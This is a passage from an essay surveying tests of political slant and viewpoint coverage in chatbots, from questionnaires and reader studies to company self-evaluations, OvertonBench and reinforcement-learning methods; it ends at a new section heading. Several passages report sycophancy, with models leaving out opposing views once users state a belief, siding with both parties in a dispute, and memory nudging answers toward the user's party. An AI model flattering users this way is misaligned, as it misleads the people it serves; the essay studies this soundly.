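A federal agency that has to buy a politically neutral model needs a way to measure neutrality. Researchers and developers have built several tests of political slant, meaning a systematic lean in a model's answers towards one political side, on a stated measure. Most of these tests find that most chatbots lean left by American standards. But a model can look fair in one test and one-sided in another, because the tests set it different tasks.

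### Questionnaires with fixed answers

Early studies mostly gave chatbots questionnaires written for people. Many used the Political Compass Test, a website that asks people whether they agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic scale and a social one. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues (2023) put hundreds of statements to ChatGPT, including some from German and Dutch voting aids, and described its orientation as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". Other researchers took questions from national surveys, which let them compare a model's answers with those of Democrats, pensioners or any other group in the survey.

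Researchers can repeat political quizzes at little expense to look for changes in chatbots' answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes such a test of seven chatbots, in which all but Grok had changed little in response to the shift of power in Washington.

Hardly anybody asks a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", as questionnaires do. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, so a model that would normally describe both sides of a question has to pick one. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the stances models express in multiple-choice tests often differ from those they express in open-ended answers. A model might tick "agree" to a higher minimum wage, yet give a user two balanced paragraphs on the subject. The questionnaire would then record a lean that the user never sees.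 A questionnaire can also miss a lean, if a model picks a neutral answer where one is offered but then writes an essay full of one side's arguments.

### What readers notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) let ordinary readers decide what counted as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans the answers in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

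*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. If only Republicans had seen it, they might have been objecting to anything short of their own opinions, but Democrats had no such reason to see a left-wing slant. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. Second was Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. On average, readers could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral ones.

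One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and readers judged it left-leaning.

Most adults know those arguments and can spot that they are missing. Readers would be less likely to notice that an answer about home carers had left out unpaid travel between clients. The method also showed readers two answers side by side, which ordinary users don't get, and comparing answers makes it easier to see that one of them leans. A user who receives only the Alibaba answer may well think it reasonable.

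Hall acknowledges another weakness of measuring bias by readers' perceptions. Readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, or judge an inaccurate answer neutral because it flatters both sides.

### Essays that nobody asked to be one-sided

To find out what models write in realistic use, Röttger and Hinck's team took 1.77 million real prompts sent to chatbots and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for requesting a piece of writing, such as "write a blog about". They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, as in "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining the issues, wordings and templates gives about 2.49 million test prompts. For their experiments, they used 1,000 of the templates, collected five responses to each prompt from eight models, and had one of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, classify the stance of each response.

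When the wording was neutral, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half its responses on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and for or against on the other 111. Some of these positions were uncontroversial, such as writing against domestic violence, but the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, which divide American voters.

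The models resembled one another closely. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each pair of models took each stance, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means no overlap. Even the least similar pair averaged 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned China, as Alibaba's model, Qwen, usually wrote favourably about the country's political system and models from elsewhere did not. The models tested were from 2024 and most were openly available, so the exact figure may no longer hold. But if it is even roughly right for current products, a user who tries the same writing task on a second chatbot will usually get the same lean. Peter and colleagues found a similar overlap in the solutions that models omit.

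Users could usually override the default stance by asking. GPT-4o-mini complied with a request for a positive piece on 167 issues and with a request for a negative one on 197. The stronger its default stance, the harder it was to change. On many issues it also added a sentence for the other side, such as conceding that capitalism has some risks in a piece praising it. The researchers classify this as a mild distortion because the user hadn't asked for it, whereas Anthropic's test treats the same habit as a good thing. That sentence may be the only sign of disagreement for someone who doesn't hear from the other side.

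### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded".

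A second model grades each response on five kinds of fault, which OpenAI calls axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones.

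OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. The total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and computer code. Even if only one response in twenty were political, fewer than 0.2% of the political ones would be biased, which is still very low. But OpenAI based the grading instructions on its own Model Spec and used its own model as the grader, so the test measures how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity. The test also left out behaviour that depends on web search.

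Anthropic's Paired Prompts test measures even-handedness, meaning whether a chatbot helps opposing political sides with equal depth and quality. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposite sides, such as an essay defending one party's health policy and an essay defending the other's. A Claude model grades the two responses together. When Anthropic published the method in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

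Anthropic checked whether the choice of grader mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models therefore grade consistently, but not necessarily correctly, because models that share a lean could make the same mistakes.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one user got a real argument and the other was told that the issue was complex. Claude's standard seems better, because a user who asked for an argument and got a platitude has not received equal help. But Llama's score is low partly because Anthropic chose the stricter grader.

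### Two good essays and no rival

Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of raising the minimum wage, and another asks for one against it. The first gets four paragraphs about rents, child poverty and studies that found few job losses. The second gets four paragraphs about small restaurants cutting shifts and studies that found larger losses. Both essays are clear and well supported, so the grader marks the pair as even-handed, which is correct under Anthropic's definition.

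But the first user has read nothing about the restaurants, and the second has read nothing about child poverty. Only the grader receives both essays. The model has served the two users equally well but separately, like a law firm that advises a landlord and his tenant in different rooms. The judge in the courtroom example benefited from having two lawyers because she heard both.

The score would also stay the same if nine users asked for the first essay for every one who asked for the second, because even-handedness depends on how a model treats requests, regardless of how many people make each one.

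Anthropic separately measures how often a response acknowledges the other side, and those rates are far lower than the even-handedness scores. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Gemini and GPT-5 did so less often. Gemini, which had the best even-handedness score of the six models, therefore mentioned opposing views less often than Llama, which had the worst. A short "although" can count as an acknowledgement, so even the 46% includes some very brief ones.

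A low rate is not necessarily a failure, because many of the prompts ask for a one-sided piece, which the developers' rules allow, and a speechwriter may already know the opposing case. But a company cannot use its even-handedness score as evidence that its users see opposing views.

### The scores in 2026

Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on its own measure. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. The improvement came from treating the two sides more equally when users asked for humorous political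 stories or asked to be persuaded of something. In the app, Fable 5.1 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

An outside test by the Washington Post was much less flattering. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to six current models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%.

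The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The companies replaced their models between tests, so each row shows results for different models from the same company.

| Company | Slant perceived by readers, 2025 | Even-handedness, November 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest | 89% | 80% |
| xAI | Second strongest | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | Weaker than xAI's | 94–95% | 43% |
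| DeepSeek | Indistinguishable from neutral | Not tested | 70% |
| Google | Indistinguishable from neutral | 97% | 7% |

A company can score well on even-handedness and badly in the Post's test because most paired prompts come from a user who has already chosen a side, while the Post's questions left the choice to the model. A model that helps each side equally well may still favor one when the user hasn't chosen.

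The companies objected to the Post's method. Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more space to add context. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The 30-word limit is artificial and, like a questionnaire, forces a choice. But it cannot fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini had the same limit and nearly always included both sides. Schaul also asked every question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable. Most likely, the test shows which arguments a model puts first, and users who get longer answers see a milder version of the same lean.

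The Post reached the models through the connection that software developers use, with personalisation switched off. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in people's own accounts. Just before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT the same election questions, twice with its memory of their earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The researchers repeated each setting so that they could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) and were not told which setting had produced it.

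Answers given with memory differed from those given without it by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory differed from each other. On average, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. The change came from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 pieces of voting advice contained an outright endorsement, both with memory on. An effect this small is unlikely to change many votes, and the figures are preliminary. But anyone who wants chatbots to make up for a missing opponent would want answers to move in the other direction, and a test run from a blank account cannot detect the shift.

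### Fifteen parties and two favourites

All these measures except some of the questionnaires assume two sides. The Dutch parliament had 15 parties when the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots as voting aids before the general election of October 2025. *AP warns* (2025) compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match people's opinions to party programmes. The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

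Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots recommended two other parties, the right-leaning VVD and the centre-left D66, much less often, and almost never suggested the Christian Democratic CDA or the left-leaning Denk. D66 then narrowly won the election, and the CDA took 18 of the 150 seats.

Polls gave the two favoured parties together just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. The gap between that share and 56% proves little by itself, because good voting advice should fit the person asking, regardless of the polls. Stronger evidence comes from the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), which points out that the chatbots missed some parties even when a user's answers matched those parties' positions exactly.

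A test on a left–right scale might have missed the problem. If GroenLinks-PvdA counts as −1 and the PVV as +1, a chatbot that recommends each of them half the time averages zero and looks neutral, even when it tells a Christian Democrat to vote for one of these two parties. It leaves out several parties she might have chosen, and she has no reason to suspect it.

TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* quotes the authority as calling the faults "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate". The authority did not accuse the companies of favouritism. Researchers in Denmark, another country with many parties, also found that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

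### Whose views does the lean match?

A chatbot can lean politically without matching the views of any actual public. Röttger and colleagues compared four models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from visitors to the website iSideWith. They scored support from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour). On average, the models were about 0.3 points from Democratic voters and about 0.8 from Republican voters, and they were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

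The models were still poor stand-ins for Democrats. On half the issues, they took a more extreme position than the voters of either party. Democratic visitors were almost evenly split on the ethics of the death penalty, at −0.04, but the models were firmly against it, at around −0.5. A user who relied on the models to learn what Democrats think would get the direction roughly right but miss the disagreement among Democrats. The comparison is limited because the website's visitors are volunteers and the researchers could use only the issues that appeared in both sources.

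Some of the apparent lean may be accuracy. If the evidence on a disputed question favours one party's position, a truthful model will look partisan to the other. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer true statements to false ones and found that this tended to produce a left-leaning bias. The Decoder objects to the Post's test on similar grounds, arguing that on some of the test's topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. Requiring balance on those topics would mean giving up facts or basic rights.

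Where accuracy explains the lean, nobody should want to remove it. The Boykoffs' study of newspapers showed how giving both sides equal space misled readers about global warming. But accuracy cannot explain all of the lean. Hall says that people often agree on the basic facts about the death penalty but disagree about which values matter most, and that most political questions need facts and values together. In Fulay and colleagues' results, the leftward effect of truthfulness was strong on climate and energy, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-5.5 argued for higher taxes on the wealthy and against the death penalty in the Post's test, so its positions on those two subjects probably have another source.

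That source could be the text the companies train on, the people they hire to rate answers, or a general instruction such as OpenAI's to encourage fairness and kindness. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model may support same-sex marriage because of an instruction like that rather than because Democrats do. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that the training data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. If so, "left-leaning" describes only the part of a model's lean that an American political scale can measure.

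### If the lean disappeared

Developers can reduce slant fairly easily. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and rated them more highly. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a note that American states remain divided. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position, so a company could reduce slant without losing popularity.

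A user who received that answer could compare two positions but would still lack the other things a rival supplies. For example, an answer on the minimum wage could score perfectly on every test described here and still leave out home carers' travel time, because no grader was looking for it.

Neutrality also has drawbacks. Hall warns that it can reinforce the status quo, which is also a political position. Gemini scored best in the Post's test because it habitually gave both sides, but it did so even on whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. It was the only model to offer an argument for conquest.

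Making every chatbot neutral might also make it less useful to consult more than one, because they could all give the same balanced answer. Hall has considered an alternative that Fisher and colleagues also describe, a market of models with different leanings. He told Harrison that this would lower the stakes, because no company would dictate values to everyone, but that people might choose a model that only repeats what they already believe. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes his broader hope for healthy competition between informed viewpoints and his fear of a media system that billionaires control.

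So far the market has not supplied much political variety. The right-wing social network Gab sells a model called Arya, which it says is built on "Christian values and conservative principles". In the Post's test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one.

A less slanted chatbot does not necessarily present more viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models that covered more of the legitimate viewpoints on a question tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

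## Can one answer contain the rival views?

A balanced answer about the minimum wage usually presents two sides, but the people affected may hold six or seven different views. Some researchers therefore want chatbots to set out every reasonable view on a question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called this Overton pluralism and distinguished it from two other kinds. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a given perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, the share of its answers that give each view matches the share of a stated population that holds it. Only Overton pluralism shows the rival views to a user who asks once without specifying a perspective.

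### Which answers count as reasonable

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapted the term to questions people ask a model. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response contains all of these answers and no others.

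An answer can qualify on evidence alone or on popularity alone. A proposal that only a few economists support qualifies if the evidence for it is promising, and so does a widespread belief with little evidence. To build a window of reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and removing the unreasonable ones. A developer could choose which to remove by polling people again, requiring a minimum level of support, or deciding for itself. They accept that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. One remedy is to state how much support each view has, but they note that models struggle to do this.

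Questions of fact can also have more than one reasonable answer. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* describes a test with 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database. In such disputes, the answer depends on whose authority a person recognises, as when two countries claim the same island. None of the four models tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting them reason before answering did more harm than good. A model can therefore fail before it has to choose between views, because it treats a disputed question as settled.

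### Counting the views in an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a score. Take a question x whose window W(x) contains |W(x)| distinct views. A model M covers a view if the people who hold it feel that the model's answer represents them. Its coverage of the question is:

coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that M's answer covers) / |W(x)|

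The OvertonScore is the model's average coverage over n questions:

OvertonScore(M) = [coverage(M, x₁) + … + coverage(M, xₙ)] / n

The highest possible score is 1. Every view counts equally, however few people hold it. In a second version, each view y counts in proportion to p(y), the share of people who hold it:

weighted coverage(M, x) = sum of p(y) over the views that M's answer covers

One of the questions was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The researchers found six distinct views among the participants. Suppose an answer covers only two of them. About 61% of participants hold the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence. About 5% hold the second, a mixed position that accepts some regulation but affirms the right to own guns. Coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, because four of the six views are missing. Weighted coverage,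 the share of participants who feel represented, is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66.

OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores on the gun question, and the other seven models in the study scored zero. Their answers may still have mentioned both gun control and gun rights, because a model gets no credit for mentioning a view unless the people who hold it feel well represented.

The choice between the weighted and unweighted scores matters most for people whose views are not yet popular. A model can leave out those views and still do well on the weighted score. The unweighted score penalises leaving them out as heavily as leaving out the majority view, but it applies the same penalty for leaving out an eccentric view with equally few supporters.

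### What eight models covered

For their benchmark, OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,208 people in the United States that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political and came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of slant. The other 45 concerned wider values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

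For each of three questions, every participant wrote a short statement of her view and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 on how well they represented her perspective. She also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. The study produced 28,992 ratings of models' answers.

The researchers grouped participants who had voted alike, so they did not have to decide in advance what the possible positions were. They adapted the grouping algorithm from Polis, an online system for finding opinion groups in large discussions. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements that members of their own group had written, and with 49% of the rest. A model covered a group's view if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4, meaning "mostly represented".

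The average OvertonScore, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, was 0.39. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest score, 0.35, and DeepSeek V3 the highest, 0.42. The table compares the average with some imaginary answers.

| Answer | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covers one view and no others | 0.17 | – |
| Covers only the largest group's view | – | 0.52 |
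| Combines the coverage of all eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Covers every view | 1 | 1 |

An answer that satisfied the largest group and ignored everyone else would score 0.524 on the weighted measure. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. The other seven models therefore represented fewer people, on average, than that one-sided answer would.

The combined score of 0.687 counts a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it. This is somewhat encouraging for people who consult several chatbots, since earlier studies had found that models' answers are very similar. But a user would have to read eight answers to each question, and nearly a third of the views would still be missing. Luck also raises the combined score, because a group has eight chances to give one high rating.

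Coverage was worse on politics. The models averaged about 0.28 on the 15 political questions and about 0.43 on the others. People also split into more groups on the political questions, 9.6 on average compared with 7.1 on the others.

Some of these groups were tiny. Only about 60 people answered each question, so the 5% who held the mixed view on guns were about three people. On a question about Russia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight views, but fewer than 7% of participants held those four, or about one person per view. A group of one counts as covered if its only member rates the answer 4, whereas a group of 36 has to average 4. The unweighted score may therefore partly measure how well a model pleased a few participants with unusual views. The weighted score is less sensitive to these few people, but it gives up the equal treatment of small groups that makes Overton pluralism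 attractive.

Neither score shows what is missing. Peter and colleagues complain that coverage studies measure how much of the window a model includes without discussing which topics fall outside it. Two models could both score 0.39 while one leaves out religious objections and the other leaves out cost, and someone trying to repair them would need to know what each one omits.

### Neutral answers with few views

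Seven of the models and all 15 political questions also appeared in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare coverage with slant. The models that readers found more neutral tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but ranked second most slanted in the earlier study.

A model can seem neutral by giving a generic centrist answer that offends nobody but omits most of the views people hold. If it includes more views, readers may notice one they dislike and call the answer biased. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it, because a correlation across only seven models has to reach about 0.75 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The safer conclusion is that neutrality and coverage are different by definition, since an answer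 can treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still omit everyone who agrees with neither.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to score newer models without recruiting more people. The judge was given a participant's written statement and her ratings of other models' answers, and predicted how she would have rated a new answer. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the 11 models. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test. The two results are not directly comparable, but they fit the idea that an answer can balance two sides and still leave out most of the views people hold.

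The judge ranked models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but its scores for individual models were less reliable. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.329, while people's ratings produced 0.226, and an error of that size could reorder most of the list. *PERSPECTRA (2026)* tested leading models on a combination of structured online debates and Reddit discussions, and found that they overestimated how many viewpoints a text contained. They also misread concessions, in which a speaker grants an opponent's point before rejecting her conclusion. A judge with these faults could count one view twice or credit an answer with a view that it mentions only to dismiss.

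### When the user reveals a belief

OvertonBench used plain questions, but people often tell a chatbot what they think before they ask. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with a framework called PLURALEVAL. The researchers collected about 1,200 discussions from three Reddit communities, two about economics and politics and one where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They split the comments into single opinions and grouped the ones that made the same point. They then had models list opinions that people might hold about the same situation, and measured how many of the groups each list covered.

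When the prompt also revealed the user's own belief, coverage fell and the models tended to leave out opposing views, even though the user had explicitly asked for a range of opinions. Someone who has already taken a side probably has the most to gain from hearing those views.

Stating a belief in the prompt also made models worse at judging what other people think. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 had to say which of two opinions had received more votes from Reddit users. Its accuracy on the personal disputes fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. The experiment tested judgements of popularity, not coverage, but it is directly relevant to representative claims. A user who says she wants longer nursery hours and then asks what most parents want may get a less accurate answer because she gave her own view first.

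PLURALEVAL used an AI judge to decide whether an answer matched an opinion, and the judge agreed with human raters on 80% of a sample of 100 pairs. Most of its mistakes were accepting related but subtly different opinions as matches, so real coverage is probably lower than measured. Peer reviewers also pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and that Mundada and colleagues had not shown that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The judge's errors and Reddit's male skew would not obviously create a fall in coverage when a belief appears, because both conditions used the same judge and the same discussions.

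A model may be able to infer a user's beliefs without being told them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs (2025)*, researchers had models infer people's political views from their past conversations, and those people mostly rated the results as somewhat or very accurate. A model that can do this could often break OpenAI's rule against adopting a viewpoint based on a guess.

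Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue that the main failure of current assistants is "sycophantic consensus", a learned tendency to agree with whoever is talking, rather than insufficient coverage of views. PLURALEVAL supports their claim about sycophancy. The OvertonBench results count against their claim about coverage, because the models covered well under half of the views even on plain questions. Removing the sycophancy would restore the views that a model leaves out in order to agree with the user, but not the views it leaves out for everybody.

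Training can reduce the flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization (2026)* describes a method that made a model less inclined to side with users on four sets of test questions. One set contains each dispute twice, once from each person's point of view. If two flatmates separately describe the same quarrel and the model tells both that they did nothing wrong, it has flattered at least one of them. The trained model did this less often than any other model in the comparison, and it was about equally likely to make the opposite mistake of blaming both.

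The same work identifies a case where listing views would be the wrong response. If a user says that she intends to harm someone, a model that withholds its judgement may seem to approve, and calmly setting out several perspectives on her plan could give that impression. A developer therefore has to decide which questions deserve a range of views before it can reward a model for covering them.

### Training a model to cover more

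In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several perspectives without being asked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each prompt, the model wrote a group of answers, and the program compared each answer's score with the group's average.

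An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for giving perspectives that differed from one another, and 0.2 for following a set format. To measure coverage, the program compared the answer's perspectives with a reference list. It matched each perspective to at most one item, so that one vague sentence about fairness wouldn't count as several views. Without the points for distinctness, the model's answers kept getting longer as it padded them to match more of the list.

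Fu and colleagues ran their tests on an adjusted version of OvertonBench with a Gemini model as the judge, so the scores are not comparable with the 0.39 from human ratings. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.337 when the prompt asked for many perspectives. After training, it scored 0.428 without such a request. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.441 with such a prompt but without the training. A user of a strong model can therefore get about as much coverage by asking for many perspectives, while training helps users who don't think to ask. In either case, the answers left out more than half of the views, according to the judge's scores.

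The reference lists are the weakest part of the method. They come from a collection of 218,000 social situations, with perspectives that a language model wrote and people later reviewed. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates and then used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five. Some situations may not have five views that anyone seriously holds, so the training could teach a model to invent disagreement. It could also teach the model to leave out real disagreements that are missing from the lists. For example, if the list for a question about home carers' pay omits their unpaid travel between clients, an answer gains no coverage points for mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups.

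### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill would have objected to getting rival views from one source. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that it is not enough for a student to learn his opponents' arguments from his own teachers, who also supply the refutations. He thought the student must hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who will defend them in earnest, as strongly as they can. Otherwise the student will not meet the arguments in their most persuasive form or feel how difficult they are to answer.

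A chatbot that lists six views is in much the same position as the teacher. It holds none of them, or at least has no stake in which one, if any, the user accepts. But it also determines how strong each view appears, the order of the views and the objections attached to each, so a summary can mention every position and still leave the user feeling that only one is sensible.

Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them, largely because he expected believers to make the best case, but they often don't. A neighbour who opposes a higher minimum wage may say only that it is common sense. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI systems argued for assigned positions and were more persuasive than elite debaters. If a model can state a view more forcefully than the people who hold it, requiring a sincere speaker could leave the listener with a weaker argument.

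Mill accepted substitutes for real opponents. Where an important truth has none, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He also wanted teachers to find a way to press the difficulties of a question on a learner like "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion", and he admired Socrates' dialogues for doing this. He would probably have preferred a good chatbot to no opposition. But his examples suggest something more combative than a list of rival views, since Socrates questioned people until they contradicted themselves.

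The persuasion experiments also differ from a pluralistic answer in ways that weaken the comparison. The AI systems argued for one side throughout a conversation and were trying to win, whereas an answer with six views gives each a paragraph at most. An argument can also persuade outsiders even if believers wouldn't recognise it as their own. A chatbot might win people over to gun rights with statistics on burglary, while many gun owners care more about independence from the government. Anthropic addresses this problem by aiming for Claude to describe each side in terms its supporters would recognise, but those supporters should judge whether a model succeeds.

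OvertonBench provides some evidence because the people who held each view rated the answers themselves. On average, about six in ten groups felt less than mostly represented by an answer. Three in ten did not feel mostly represented by any of the eight answers available. By contrast, participants agreed with 85% of the statements from their own group.

That contrast favours the human writers, partly because the algorithm had grouped people by their votes on these statements, which partly guaranteed agreement within each group. Each participant also spoke only for herself, while a model's answer had to serve every group at once. A low rating could mean that the model stated a view badly or left it out. The results show that believers often don't recognise their views in a model's general answer, but not whether a model could state a particular view as well as its believers can.

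A fairer test would have a model write a short statement of each view, mix these with statements by people who hold that view, and ask others who hold it to rate them all without knowing the source. If the model's statements were rated as highly, Mill's objection would be much weaker for views with a large published literature, such as those on gun control. It would remain stronger for views that few people have written down, because the model's training data may not include them.

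### Who draws the window

A chatbot with a perfect OvertonScore would let users compare views without requesting an opposing one, which would improve on a typical answer today. The framing experiments suggest that it might also protect users from one-sided arguments if it made each case about equally strong.

The chatbot might also raise issues that its users had not considered, depending on how the developer identified the views. Participants in OvertonBench wrote in their own words, so someone asked about the minimum wage could reply that unpaid travel matters more. If enough others voted as she did, her complaint would become one of the views that a model has to cover. A list written in advance by a language model is less likely to include it.

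Covering every view would not give anyone an independent motive to object. The company could remove a view from the window, and because the answers are private, the people who hold it might never find out. A user who found one of the views attractive would also have nobody to join or vote for, unless the chatbot told her who holds it. Developers could easily fix this last problem. If an answer names a carers' union and describes its position, the user can contact the union, which can tell her if the chatbot got its position wrong.

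Whoever sets the Overton window therefore has considerable power over what users consider reasonable. In OvertonBench, the window came from 1,208 English speakers in one country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone claiming pluralism has to state whose judgements define success. They reviewed research published up to October 2026 and found 29 works that specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of real people to measure it against. Only four of these concerned Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population. None compared countries or tested whether an answer covered the range of views within a subgroup.

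This is a serious gap for questions about what a group wants. If one adult in a hundred is a home carer, a sample of 1,208 contains about 12 carers. If each person gets three of the 60 questions, the average question would reach fewer than one carer. A chatbot could then cover every view the survey found about carers' pay without representing a single carer. To find the range of views among carers, the developer would have to survey them directly or get a list of views from an organisation that works with them. The organisation would then be making its own representative claim, which some carers would dispute.

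## Would matching the user or the population help?

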